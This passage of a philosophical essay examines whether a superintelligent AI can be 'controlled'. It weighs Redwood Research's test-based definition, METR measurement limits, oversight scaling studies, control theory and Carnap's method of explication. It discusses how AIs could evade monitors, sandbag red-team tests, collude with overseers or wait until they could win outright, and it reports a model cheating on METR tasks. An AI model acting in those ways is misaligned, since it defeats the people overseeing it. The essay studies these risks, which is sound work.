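*The Problem*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports its research scientists' view that smarter-than-human AI built this decade would lead to an unprecedented catastrophe. That could happen only if the safety measures failed, so the view implies that control would almost certainly be absent. The case for it is stronger if engineers keep missing flaws in their safety measures and more capable AIs keep finding them, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026. Carlsmith adds that a superintelligence might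 have some plans that no human could think of in advance, and others that no human could recognise even while they were under way. Close supervision might stop the first kind but not the second.

This pessimism is more convincing for an AI that runs a laboratory than for one that only factorises numbers, but in either case a critic who holds it must accept that the definition means something.

### What Redwood Research concedes

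Greenblatt and Shlegeris of Redwood Research agree with much of this. In their 2024 essay, they expect that safety with "wildly superintelligent" AIs will be impossible to ensure without alignment or some other approach that goes beyond black-box methods. Black-box methods rely only on what an AI can do, and make no assumptions about its inner workings or how its training will carry over to new situations. They work only if the strongest AI isn't too far ahead of the people and weaker AIs that check it.

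Redwood Research counts an AI as "uncontrollable" if it is so good at evading safety measures or at sabotaging evaluations that controlling it is infeasible. The term therefore covers both AIs that safety measures can't control and AIs whose safety measures can't be reliably tested. An AI that could spoil every evaluation would be uncontrollable in this sense even if its safety measures happened to be strong enough.

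The authors draw the line at an AI that is far beyond humans in a few dangerous areas, mainly hacking, persuasion and the manipulation of scientific results or arguments, rather than at general intelligence. They compare the AI with a team of people who have good tools and perhaps months to work. If the AI can quickly and unobtrusively do something dangerous that such a team could not do, or could not understand, control will probably fail. An AI that is wildly superhuman at Go poses no such problem. Rudnick's argument, by contrast, depends on the AI being more intelligent overall.

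In his interview with Filan, Greenblatt said that a red team should look for the best plans an AI could follow, not the plans the team imagines an evil AI would have. This makes the test stricter, but people can only choose among plans they can think of. Shlegeris answered "Definitely" when Filan asked whether part of the case assumes that the AI isn't so much smarter than people that it could "hack the universe just by writing a math paper".

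Redwood Research expects control evaluations to understate the danger even for early systems. If an evaluation put the chance of catastrophe from scheming AIs below 1%, Redwood would guess that the real chance was 5% to 20%, because the evaluation itself might have failed. That is a large correction for systems Redwood thinks people can test, and nobody would know how large a correction to make for a superintelligence.

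The definition's proponents hope that people can put off building systems that outmatch their testers, perhaps for decades, and they give an example of how little time this might lose. Suppose that making all earlier safety work obsolete would take 30 years of ordinary research, and that setting up the safety measures takes three months. An AI that speeds up research 30 times would finish the whole job in a year and three months. One that speeds it up 3,000 times would finish the research in a few days, but the setup would still take three months, so the far more dangerous AI would save only about a year. However, they also expect that if companies develop AI as fast as they can, the first uncontrollable AI may come only six months or a year after the first useful and controllable one.

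A critic such as Yampolskiy, whose subject was always superintelligence, can fairly say that this changes the subject. He doubted that people could control an AI far smarter than themselves, and the leading advocates of control largely agree on the practical question, saying that their methods would not be enough for such an AI. This does not mean they accept Rudnick's argument, because an approach can be unreliable for an AI without control of that AI being a contradiction. The definition still covers superintelligence, but the method of checking whether a system meets it does not. Someone who cites Redwood's work as evidence that people could control a superintelligence is claiming more than Redwood does.

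### An instrument at its limit

To know whether its red team is good enough, a developer has to measure what the AI can do, which is already difficult. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task at which the model would succeed half the time. It measures length by how long the task takes a human expert, and most of the tasks involve software. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. METR had explained in March that the collection had only about 230 tasks and that none took longer than 30 hours. A model that can do nearly all of them might have a horizon of 20 hours or 200 hours.

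The next difficulty was cheating, which METR defines as exploiting flaws in the test or using forbidden methods instead of solving the task. In an evaluation published in June, METR (2026) reported that it had caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. The model's estimated horizon depended almost entirely on how METR handled those attempts.

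| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (the standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | none stated |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the long-term trend and on other scores supplied by OpenAI, the company that made the model.

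These figures measure skill at software tasks, not control, and the standard method may leave out the evidence most relevant to a control test. When a model breaks a test's rules, it makes sense to count the attempt as a failure, because the model has not shown that it can do the task. But it has shown some skill at finding flaws in its surroundings, which a hostile AI would need and which none of the three figures measures.

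METR was also somewhat reassured that OpenAI had found and reported the model's fairly open misbehaviour. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. Outsiders who see a model only before its release can't tell whether it really behaves better or just hides its misbehaviour, because finding out requires deep access to the company's systems.

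METR has since improved its tests. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented new evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, though the full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR added tasks that it estimates take people far longer than the old ones, and some that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish doubles about every 3.6 months.

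Bridgman also had to devise new gauges as his pressures rose, so the failure of one instrument doesn't mean nothing is left to measure. But METR's scale depends on human work. If the reported rate continued for three years, task length would double ten times, from 40 hours to about 41,000, or roughly 20 years of one person's full-time work. Nobody could time an expert on such a task. METR already uses experts' estimates where it has no reliable human times, and for tasks this long it would have to rely on them almost completely. Testers might instead use problems whose answers are easy to check, but these would reveal little about abilities such as persuasion.

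### AI systems as testers

If people are too weak to test a superintelligence, they could get help from other AIs. Control researchers already do this on a small scale. They call a model "trusted" if it is too weak for anyone to worry that it is scheming. In his interview with Filan, Shlegeris gave GPT-4 as an example. This kind of trust doesn't require evidence about the model's goals. But a model that weak is a poor match for a superintelligence, and a model strong enough to test one could itself be scheming. People would then need evidence that the stronger model was aligned, which control was supposed to make unnecessary.

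Developers could avoid the mismatch by using a copy of the AI as the attacker, since the copy has the same abilities. Control evaluations partly do this. Redwood Research describes a red team that thinks of attacks and then tries to train the actual AI to carry them out, so the attacks use the AI's skill, but the ideas still come from people. With a superintelligence, people would need the AI's ideas as well, and a scheming copy could withhold its best ones. If the copy defeats the safety measures, they are inadequate, but its failure could mean either that they are good or that it didn't try.

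Getting an AI to do its best at one task is easier than aligning it in general, especially if developers can see whether it succeeded and reward it for doing so. Redwood Research expects this to work fairly well for early systems but doesn't think people can rule out sabotage. Getting an AI to do its best would be much harder if it could use attacks nobody else knew about, because developers could not tell from the results that it was holding back.

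Today's models also seem to be better at attacking than at designing tests. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, which its researchers then scored. Newsroom America reports that the researchers considered none of the evaluations useful. Designing an evaluation is a different task from attacking a deployment, and models may soon get better at it. For now, a company that let AIs run its whole testing programme would be relying on their judgement, which is weaker than people's.

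A more ambitious plan is a chain in which a trusted AI checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still, until the last AI checked is a superintelligence. Each gap is small, so each test might be fair. But passing a control evaluation shows only that the AI couldn't cause the listed outcomes in that deployment. A scheming AI could pass, still be scheming when people made it the next tester, and then approve a dangerous successor. Control evaluations alone therefore can't support more than one step of the chain. Each further step requires evidence that the newly tested AI will test honestly, which is evidence of alignment. This problem doesn't depend on Gumbau Mezquita's proof about supervisors that rewrite themselves.

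### How well weaker overseers do

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how the chance of successful oversight falls as the gap in ability grows. They treated oversight as a contest between an AI trying to evade it and a usually weaker AI trying to stop the first. They had language models play four games: Mafia, a party game in which villagers look for a hidden killer; a debate in front of a judge; a search for flaws deliberately hidden in programs; and a role-played escape from a fictional company.

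Engels and colleagues rated the models with the Elo system from chess, in which a player rated 400 points higher than an opponent should win about ten games out of eleven. Each model had two ratings for every game, one as an overseer and one as an opponent. It also had a general rating based on which models' answers people preferred. They fitted lines to these ratings and used them to predict how often oversight would succeed when the opponent's general rating was 400 points above the overseer's.

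| Game | Predicted success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Hidden flaws in programs | 10.0% |
| Role-played escape | 9.4% |

The result for debate is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time. The rates fall further as the gap grows. These figures already account for chains of overseers, using the number of steps most likely to succeed.

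A chain helps only if overseers have an advantage over opponents of equal ability. Suppose that this advantage is worth 800 points, and that a gain in general ability helps both sides equally. Under Engels and colleagues' formula, a single overseer facing an AI 800 points more able than itself succeeds half the time, because the advantage and the gap cancel. If the gap is split into five steps of 160 points, each step succeeds about 97.5% of the time, and all five succeed about 88% of the time. Without any such advantage, one step across a 400-point gap succeeds about 9% of the time, but two steps of 200 points both succeed only about 6% of the time.

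Engels and colleagues compare the failure rates they want to estimate with American safety standards, which require the chance of damage to a nuclear reactor's core to be below one in 10,000 a year. The predicted failure rates are thousands of times higher, though losing one of these games is much less serious than a nuclear accident. The models were also only playing assigned roles, and ratings based on people's preferences are an imperfect measure of ability. Engels and colleagues did not test full control deployments, where overseers could have several safety measures to back them up, and they recommend doing so next. The figures suggest that oversight gets harder quickly as the gap in ability grows, but they aren't estimates of the chance of controlling a superintelligence.

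Other studies mostly show a trend in the same direction. *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises earlier research in which weak language models could usefully judge stronger ones under some conditions, but not when the gap between them was too large. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) tested monitors of three sizes on eight models that had learned to cheat in mathematics. Larger monitors caught more cheating, though the largest did little better than one a fifth of its size. Cheating by stronger models was harder to catch.

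Overseers don't always need to be nearly as capable as the AI they check. *FormalJudge* (2026) tested judges on 200 deceptive and 200 honest records from agents of each size. Ordinary AI judges became less accurate as the agents became more capable. A small judge that only had to pick out facts, and left the logic to a conventional program, remained accurate on agents about ten times its size. This result is encouraging for tasks where people can state exactly what counts as deception, but it provides little evidence about other tasks.

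A small gap in ability is not enough either. In *The Oversight Gap* (2026), nine monitoring models scored 30 to 49 points below the best possible score, which a 20-line program achieved. The more capable models did no better, although a sample of nine could reveal only a strong relationship between capability and score. The models were almost perfect once someone told them what to compare, so they had the ability they needed but did not know what to look for. A developer therefore can't assume that a red team as clever as the AI will find what the AI would find.

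People may also fail to notice when a task is beyond their ability. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people as they supervised AI agents. The participants ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the evidence that would have revealed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found far more of the defects on some tasks than on others. A red team's belief that it is good enough is therefore weak evidence that it is.

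### Whether only a superintelligence can stop another

If weaker overseers can't control a superintelligence, people may need superintelligent overseers. Carlsmith considers the hypothesis that only another superintelligent agent can stop a superintelligent agent from gaining a decisive advantage. He finds this worryingly plausible but not certain. He doubts that people helped only by fairly weak AIs could reliably block every route to takeover while a superintelligence did useful work in a complex setting. He thinks they would need serious help from more advanced AIs.

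The hypothesis is false if it covers every possible deployment, since a short program can check the AI that factorises numbers. It is much more plausible for an AI with many ways to affect the world. Even then, people who had prepared for years and controlled the AI's computers and power supply might have advantages that outweighed its intelligence, though nobody has tested this.

If the hypothesis is true, superintelligent overseers create a new danger, because they could cooperate with the AI they are meant to stop. Carlsmith points out that if all the AIs together could take over, cooperating gives each of them a way to do so. He does not think people would certainly fail to prevent this.

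The test-based definition can still apply when one superintelligence oversees another, because a deployment includes the overseers and a strategy can involve several AIs. Suppose the limit on the risk of catastrophe is 1%, and two superintelligences would each have a 0.5% chance of causing one alone but a 60% chance together. Each would pass a perfect test on its own, but the deployment is not controlled if they can coordinate. Testing each AI alone is therefore not enough to justify relying on one of them as an overseer. The developer also needs either a reliable way to keep them from cooperating or good evidence that at least one would refuse to.

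## Whether control is a misleading analogy from engineering

Whether people or other AIs oversee the AI, a critic may still object to calling the result "control". Engineers gave the word an exact sense while working on things like boilers and aircraft, and the critic thinks it raises expectations nobody can meet with an AI. But engineers use the word for several different things, and Redwood's definition resembles only some of them.

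### Thermostats and cows

A heating system has all the basic parts of a control system. Someone chooses a goal state, say a room at 20°C. A thermometer (the sensor) measures the actual temperature, and a thermostat (the controller) compares the two and switches the boiler on if the room is too cold. When the thermometer shows that the room has reached 20°C, the thermostat switches the boiler off. Engineers call this loop feedback. It works without information about why the room cooled, so it can cope with a frost or an open window.

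Feedback of this kind responds only after something has gone wrong, so Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, call it error-controlled. They contrast it with regulation that responds to the cause of a disturbance. A cow has both kinds. If its blood cools, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat. But if icy air blows past the cow, the temperature in its brain rises without falling first, because nerves in its skin have already detected the cold. Error-controlled regulation always leaves some variation, whereas regulation by causes can in principle be perfect.

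Waiting for the error is useless when the error is a catastrophe, so AI safety measures have to respond to something earlier, such as an attempt to cause one.

### Steering a system anywhere

Around 1960 the engineer Rudolf Kalman worked out how to tell whether a system is controllable, meaning that some sequence of inputs can take it from any state to any other in a finite time.

Suppose two numbers describe the state of a machine. At each step the first number stays the same and the second doubles, and the operator then adds an amount u of her choice to both. In matrix notation, if x is the present state, the next state is Ax + Bu, where A = diag(1, 2) describes what the machine does by itself and B = (1, 1) describes the effect of one unit of input. A unit added now changes the state by B, and a unit added one step earlier has by now changed it by AB, which is (1, 2). B and AB point in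 different directions, so the matrix [B, AB], which has them as its columns, has rank 2, and the operator can reach every state by combining them. To get from (0, 0) to (3, 5), for example, she adds 2 and then 1.

If her input affects only the first number, B is (1, 0) and AB is also (1, 0). The matrix has rank 1, and she cannot affect the second number. If that number starts at 1, it will pass 1,000 in ten steps whatever she does.

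Yampolskiy includes this kind of uncontrollability among the results that he thinks count against controlling AI, and points out that perfect control can be unattainable even for fairly simple systems. But neither Kalman's property nor Redwood's implies the other. The operator of the controllable machine can reach (3, 5) but can't stay there, because the second number doubles at the next step and any input that corrects it also changes the first. If only states near (3, 5) were acceptable, she would fail even though she can steer the machine anywhere. If the second number in the other machine halved at each step instead of doubling, she still couldn't influence it, but if the only unacceptable outcome were that it passed 100, that outcome would never happen.

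Keeping a system within limits is a closer match. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a thermostat that keeps a room between 19°C and 25°C, and calls the acceptable states the good set. It defines a regulator as good if, from some starting states, the system never leaves the good set. The starting state matters because a room at 24°C with a fire in the corner will soon be too hot. Similarly, whether a deployment is controlled depends on what the AI can already reach when the period begins. The paper's definition requires the system to stay within the good set forever and leaves chance out, whereas Redwood's has an end date and allows a small probability of failure.

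### Ashby's law

W. Ross Ashby was a psychiatrist who became one of the leading figures in cybernetics, and critics of AI control use two of his results. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, set out the law of requisite variety, which limits what any regulator can achieve. If a regulator responds in the same way to two different disturbances, *The Law of Requisite Variety* explains, it will get two different results. To block every disturbance completely, it therefore needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances. The general form is

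V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K.

V stands for variety, the number of possibilities, which is easiest to count in binary digits. E is the set of outcomes that matter, D the disturbances and R the regulator's responses. K is the variety that passive buffering removes, as insulation does in a house. With 64 possible disturbances (six binary digits), eight responses (three digits) and no buffering, there will be at least eight outcomes. Reducing these to one requires either 64 responses or buffering that removes three digits of variety.

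Yampolskiy argues that a superintelligence faces almost endless possibilities in the real world, so a regulator with enough variety to keep it safe would have to be able to create new knowledge of every kind. He says such a regulator would itself be uncontrollable.

The law is correct, but it applies only when different disturbances, met with the same response, lead to results that differ in some way people care about. Good safety measures are often designed so that this condition fails. Cutting the power in time stops a thousand different plans in the same way. The sealed computer described earlier needs no responses at all, because its walls are pure buffering. The law is a bigger problem where each attack needs its own response. An AI that can talk to a hundred employees might find a different argument for each of them, and no single rule would deal with all the arguments.

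Ashby did not see his law as a reason to despair. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, he compares it to the conservation of energy, which at first seemed only to forbid things such as perpetual motion but proved very valuable to engineers.

### What a good regulator has to know

The other result is Conant and Ashby's theorem that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. In their example of regulation, a hunter shooting at a pheasant has to adjust his aim to the bird's angle of approach and the direction of the wind. Yampolskiy draws the natural conclusion for AI that people can't control a superintelligence because they can't model one.

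Conant and Ashby prove the narrower claim that the simplest of the best regulators always gives the same response in the same situation. They count a regulator as best if it makes the outcomes as little spread out as possible, measured by entropy. Suppose that a regulator's responses in one situation sometimes lead to one outcome and sometimes to another. It could reduce the spread by producing whichever of the two is already more common overall more often, so it was not the best possible regulator. The best regulator therefore gets a single outcome in each situation. Several responses might produce that outcome, but the simplest regulator uses only one of them.

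In the theorem, "model" means only this rule from situations to responses. The rule need not include any understanding of the system, and one that gave the same response in every situation would qualify if no other rule did better. Conant and Ashby also acknowledge that some equally successful regulators are not models, though they call these unnecessarily complex. Because they measure success by the spread of outcomes instead of harm, a regulator that caused the same disaster every time would count as perfectly successful.

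Virgo and colleagues agree that the theorem does not prove what its title claims, and they prove a replacement. Whenever an agent keeps a system within the good set, an observer can consistently describe the agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. But these beliefs may be trivial, which explains why some simple machines regulate well with no apparent model. A locked door that stays shut whatever the prisoner does would presumably have a trivial model of the prisoner. So neither theorem shows that people must understand a superintelligence to limit what it does.

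Conant and Ashby's proof also contains an assumption that helps the critics. They call the regulated system the regulator's "opponent", but they assume that how often it does each thing stays the same or changes only slowly. This assumption fits a pheasant, whose flight doesn't depend on what it has learned about the hunter's aim, but an AI that worked out how its overseers respond could change its behaviour suddenly. The theorem does not apply to such a system.

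### A system that studies the engineer

The analogy may mislead because an engineer who controls a boiler has a model of how it behaves and can rely on feedback from its sensors, while a developer of advanced AI may have neither. Nobody can write down equations that predict what such an AI will do, and it may learn where the sensors are, which readings raise an alarm and when people are watching. A boiler's thermometer can be faulty, but an AI could use what it has learned to falsify the readings.

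The AI researcher Stuart Russell writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that in control theory, as in most AI research, people choose a cost and the machine minimises it. He expects this to go wrong with a capable enough machine, because the machine would acquire resources and defend itself against anyone who might interfere with its objective. On this view, a further difference is that an AI resembles the thermostat more than the room. It is a controller with a goal of its own, and people are among the disturbances it corrects. Russell's remedy is to build machines that are uncertain about what people want and therefore have a reason to let people switch them off. That is a form of alignment, so it would not make a deployment controlled in Redwood's sense.

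Yampolskiy quotes Chong, a control engineer, who describes the AI problem as "controlling controllers" and finds it not so different, in principle, from the problems in control textbooks. Yampolskiy himself says that control theory applies directly to superintelligence, and his argument requires this because it uses the theory's impossibility results. A critic who thinks the engineering notion of control doesn't transfer to AI can't also rely on those results, because they wouldn't transfer either.

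### Several control problems since Wiener

Adam Elkus adds that writers on technology have always had more than one control problem. In *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem*, he starts with Norbert Wiener, who explained how a program could learn to beat its own designer at a game. A program can do this if the legal moves are known, there is a clear way to score them, and it can adjust its play to score higher. Wiener connected this with stories in which someone gives a careless order to a powerful servant, like the apprentice in Goethe's poem who enchants a broom and can't make it stop. Engineers who think of the problem this way see the solution as specifying more carefully what the machine should do.

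From the late 1960s, critics asked whose purposes the machine served. Elkus cites Rittel and Webber, who wrote in 1973 that questions of social policy have no "definitive and objective answers". By this account, technology may do exactly what its designers intended and still fail many of the people it affects. The remedy Elkus associates with this view is to give those people a say in the technology's design and use.

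The political theorist Langdon Winner thought that people adopt a technology to improve their lives but gradually come to depend on it, until they are meeting its requirements instead of their own needs. This can happen even if the technology has no goals. Elkus gives the small example of software users who work around a bug for so long that they forget it is a bug. His larger example is armed forces that buy computers to become more flexible but end up more centralised, because generals give in to the temptation to command corporals by video.

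Elkus is most critical of the tradition that runs from Alan Turing and I. J. Good to today's fears of superintelligence. He thinks its followers have adopted the conventions of horror films, in which the creature is hostile, foresees every move and adapts to every trap. Once people assume all that, he says, nothing can stop the creature, and funding mathematical research seems a disappointing response.

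This is unfair to researchers who try to estimate what an AI could do, but it does identify a mistake. If we assume an adversary can overcome anything, then by definition no one can control it. Redwood's definition avoids this mistake by requiring us to find out what the AI can do, so the answer may differ from one deployment to another. However, the definition deals with a hostile agent, so it would miss the dependence that Winner feared, just as it misses the passive loss of control described earlier.

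### Coexistence instead of control

The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig thinks control is the wrong aim. He argued in 2019 that a superintelligence would probably pose a political problem rather than a technological one. People would have to find a way to live in peace with other intelligent agents when each side could harm the other. He says that attempts to control a superintelligence rely on doubtful assumptions about how intelligent agents behave, and might cause the catastrophe they are meant to prevent.

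In another article, which *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* summarises, Totschnig objects to the assumption that an AI must have a fixed final goal. He considers an agent fully autonomous only if it can change its goals, and thinks its values would guide the change. This challenges anyone who hopes to make a superintelligence safe by giving it the right goal at the start. It is much less of a problem for the test-based definition, which covers every strategy an AI could carry out, including those it would choose after changing its goals.

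His warning that control could backfire is harder to answer. The definition already assumes that the AI may attack, so the limit on the chance of harm still applies if safety measures anger it, but only to that deployment. By securely controlling this year's AI, a company might teach next year's stronger one that people are its enemies.

Coexistence is difficult too, because agreements usually need some means of enforcement. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a paper on the legal status of AI, observes that licensing, liability and sanctions all depend on the state's power to compel obedience, which a superintelligence might escape. Totschnig's picture requires that people and the AI each be able to harm the other, since an AI that people cannot harm has little reason to bargain. Keeping the power to harm it would probably mean limiting what the AI can reach, which is a large part of what control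 researchers work on. Such limits are compatible with a treaty, just as countries that sign arms treaties also guard their missiles. But a treaty with an AI could not by itself make a deployment controlled, because breaking the treaty is one of the strategies open to the AI.

### Safes instead of thermostats

The test-based definition takes its idea of control from security engineering, the design of systems that must withstand deliberate attack. Redwood's comparison with a company that assumes some of its employees are dishonest comes from the same field. The term "red team" comes from military exercises in which some participants play the enemy.

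Engineers test a fire door by heating it and measuring how long it lasts. Testing a safe requires people who look for its weak points, because a burglar would. Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing company, has skilled people study a safe's drawings and then attack it. A TL-30 rating means that the safe's door withstood half an hour of work with common hand and power tools. Because the rating specifies an attacker, a set of tools and a time, a buyer can use it to decide whether a guard would arrive soon enough.

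Redwood's definition has the same structure, so the objection to thermostats doesn't apply to it. A security engineer expects a burglar, unlike heat leaking from a room, to study her work, and she tests the safe because she can't predict what he will do. This answers Aguirre's worry that people might apply a notion made for tools to an opponent. The definition also partly answers Watson and Brezovec, who say that outsiders can only disturb a system and never command it. It requires only that outsiders can stop the system from causing certain outcomes, as a safe can stop a burglar without commanding him.

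The charge applies to only part of control theory. In the 1950s the mathematician Rufus Isaacs, at the RAND Corporation, began to develop differential games, in which two opponents steer the same system towards opposing goals. In his best-known example, the driver of a fast car with a wide turning circle tries to run down a slower pedestrian who can change direction instantly. Whether the driver can always succeed depends on the two speeds, the turning circle and how close the car has to get. Later engineers designed controllers for the worst possible disturbance rather than a typical one.

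Suppose a boat has to stay within ten metres of a buoy, and an opponent chooses the current, which can push the boat up to one metre a minute in either direction along a line. If the engine can move the boat two metres a minute, the helmsman can cancel each minute's drift during the next, and the boat will never be more than a metre from the buoy at the end of any minute. Even a superintelligence choosing the current could not push the boat out of range. If the engine manages only half a metre a minute, a child who always pushes the same way will push the boat out of range in a little over 20 minutes.

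The guarantee holds however intelligent the opponent is, because it rests on a limit to the opponent's strength. The mathematics therefore shows that controlling an opponent is a coherent engineering idea. But Isaacs could list every move available to the driver and the pedestrian. AI developers have no such list for a real computer network, so they have to fall back on testers, as manufacturers of safes do.

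### Familiar opponents and survivable losses

A critic can accept all this and still object that the analogy is misleading. Security engineers have dealt with opponents of roughly human ability, and with losses that their clients could survive. Anyone who calls a superintelligence "controlled" in their sense may therefore be relying on confidence that the engineers gained under much easier conditions.

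The point about ability is largely right. The strongest opponents in ordinary security planning are well-funded people. Elkus writes that computer security grew out of protecting military and industrial organisations, whose assumed enemy was a foreign army or intelligence service. Such an enemy is far more capable than a burglar but still thinks at human speed. Even against human opponents the record is mixed, and Russell cites the lack of success in containing malicious software as a reason to doubt that anyone could enforce rules for safe AI. The safe maker's method fails for an AI far beyond its testers because they could not match the attacker.

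The point about losses is partly right. A bank that suffers a break-in can compensate its customers and repair the flaw, and much of what security engineers know comes from attacks that succeeded. Yampolskiy goes further, saying that where human survival is at risk, "there is no such thing as partial safety". This confuses how bad an outcome is with how likely it is. Extinction has no degrees, but a 1% chance of it is much better than a 50% chance, and anyone choosing between two sets of safety measures needs to know how likely extinction is under each. His claim is easier to defend if he means that society should not accept even a 1% chance, but that is an argument about how much risk to accept.

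Security engineers have also worked to prevent irreversible losses. American rules require at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon, and many of the weapons have locks that need a code from higher up the chain of command. The people who designed these measures assumed that a trusted insider might turn against them, and did not wait for a theft to reveal weaknesses. No one has ever set off a nuclear weapon without authority. But the possible thieves were human and few in number, and a bomb cannot help someone steal it. The example shows that people can apply security methods to catastrophic risks, but it is weak evidence of how well those methods would work against an AI.

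AI developers can recover some of the bank's advantage by learning from minor incidents, but an AI that understood this would have a reason to avoid causing any until it could win outright.

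## Whether preventing catastrophe is what critics meant by control

Suppose a company's safety measures made it impossible for its AI to cause any of the disasters on the company's list. A critic might still say that this doesn't answer her question. She asked whether people can steer an AI that is smarter than they are, so that it does what they choose and changes course when they change their minds. A company could prevent every disaster on its list and still be unable to steer its AI in this way.

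Rudnick and Yampolskiy both sometimes use "control" in this fuller sense, and so do most people, but Redwood Research uses it in a narrower one. Researchers often replace an everyday concept with a more exact one, and philosophers have argued since the mid-twentieth century about when this helps and when it only avoids the original question. Most of that argument is about a method proposed by Rudolf Carnap.

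### Carnap's method

Carnap, a German-American philosopher of science, called this kind of replacement explication. *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy* (Pinder 2018) illustrates it with the word "planet". When astronomers found Eris, a body more massive than Pluto, they could not say whether it was the tenth planet, because the word had no accepted definition. In 2006 they adopted one that excluded both Eris and Pluto. They chose it because it gave them a better way to sort the objects they were finding, not because they had discovered that people were always wrong to call Pluto a planet.

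Carnap judged a new concept by four criteria, which he explained using the replacement of "warmer" by "temperature".

- *Similarity*: people can use the new concept in most cases where they used the old one. What feels warmer usually has a higher temperature.
- *Exactness*: explicit rules say when the new concept applies. For temperature, the rules refer to thermometers.
- *Fruitfulness*: the new concept helps people to state general truths, such as the law that relates the temperature of a gas to its pressure and volume.
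- *Simplicity*: among concepts that do well on the other criteria, the simplest is best.

All four are matters of degree, and Carnap let a new concept differ greatly from the old one if there was something to gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* repeats his example of whales. People had clearly counted them as fish, but biologists found it more useful to adopt a concept of fish that excluded them.

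On this view, no explication is the correct one, and a single word may need several. Carnap himself distinguished two senses of "confirm". Evidence may confirm a theory by making it probable, or merely by making it more probable than it was. A positive test might raise the chance that a patient has a rare disease from 0.1% to 5%, which confirms the diagnosis only in the second sense, because the patient still probably doesn't have the disease. Carl Hempel had shown that several plausible assumptions about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other. Carnap removed the paradox by pointing out that the assumptions don't all concern the same sense.

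People can make the same mistake with the word "control." When they say "we are in control," they may mean that the AI can't cause a catastrophe or that they decide what it does. An argument that starts with the first meaning and ends with the second doesn't prove its conclusion.

### Strawson's objection

In 1963 the philosopher P. F. Strawson objected that explication cannot solve the problems philosophers usually care about. He argued that these problems arise from everyday concepts, so anyone who answers them with a scientific concept has changed the subject. He compared this to handing a physiology textbook to someone who says, with a sigh, that he wishes he understood the human heart.

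In Pinder's example, a plate feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. It can't be both, and there seems to be no reason to say that only one of them is wrong, so it seems that the plate is neither. If we talk about temperature instead, the puzzle never arises, since a thermometer will show that at least one of them has misjudged the plate. But we still don't know whether a person can be mistaken about what is warm, in the everyday sense, or why the argument looked convincing. Strawson thought a solution had to both find the mistake and explain its appeal.

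Carnap replied that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, useful for many purposes but too crude for some. A bacteriologist who needs very thin slices uses a microtome, a special cutting instrument, and nobody accuses him of evading the problem of how to use a pocketknife. Patrick Maher, a later defender of explication, considered this a poor analogy because the bacteriologist never had a problem about pocketknives, whereas Strawson's philosopher does want to understand the everyday concept. Carnap also thought that many philosophical problems came from loose wording, so that nothing is lost when they disappear.

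Pinder takes a position between the two. He recommends trying to rebuild the original puzzle with the new concept. If each step still looks plausible, the new concept may help to show what went wrong. If the puzzle can't be rebuilt, anyone who gives up the old concept altogether has changed the subject, unlike someone who keeps both concepts and compares them.

Rudnick's argument passes this check. Its key premise, restated in Redwood's terms, is that only people at least as smart as a superintelligence could keep the chance of disaster low whatever the superintelligence tried. The restated premise is about as convincing as the original. The sealed computer shows that it is false, and the comparison with chess helps explain its appeal, since the better player wins a fair game. A reply that uses Redwood's definition therefore still addresses the charge of contradiction as it was meant.

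The critic's question about steering fails the check. She might ask whether people could get a superintelligence to design the kind of city they want to live in. The nearest question in Redwood's terms is whether they could keep the chance of certain disasters below a limit while it designed the city. They might succeed and still get a city nobody likes. Strawson's objection is correct here, and no improvement in red teaming would change that.

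How much blame Redwood deserves for changing the subject depends on whether its researchers want to replace the old concept of control or add a new one. They appear to be adding one, since Greenblatt and Shlegeris stated their technical sense openly and kept it separate from alignment. The subject changes when someone else cites a good result in a control evaluation to claim that people can direct the AI.

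### Setting goals and getting them

Critics who want a fuller definition of control have several to choose from. Chin and colleagues start from the premise that people want control in order to get what they care about, and that power over other things is only sometimes a means to this. A farmer who can't cook, for example, will go hungry even after a great harvest. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The definition excludes goals that will be met whatever people do, so nobody controls the sunrise. A lottery winner doesn't control the draw either, because she could not win reliably.

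The critics think control has four requirements, which can be illustrated by a hospital trying to shorten its waiting times. First, its managers must be able to choose that goal and revise it later. Second, they must notice how long patients are waiting, decide what to do and act on the decision. Third, they need enough different ways to respond when something goes wrong (Ashby's requisite variety). Fourth, the departments must not work against one another or against the hospital as a whole.

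None of this mentions controlling an AI. The hospital might control its waiting times while using an AI that nobody there could outwit. It might also keep its AI perfectly confined and still lose control of waiting times because of a flood of computer-generated complaints. Chin and colleagues say that any claim about control has to specify who is in control and at what level. The managers may control the waiting times while the nurses have lost control of their working day.

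### Answering for what a machine does

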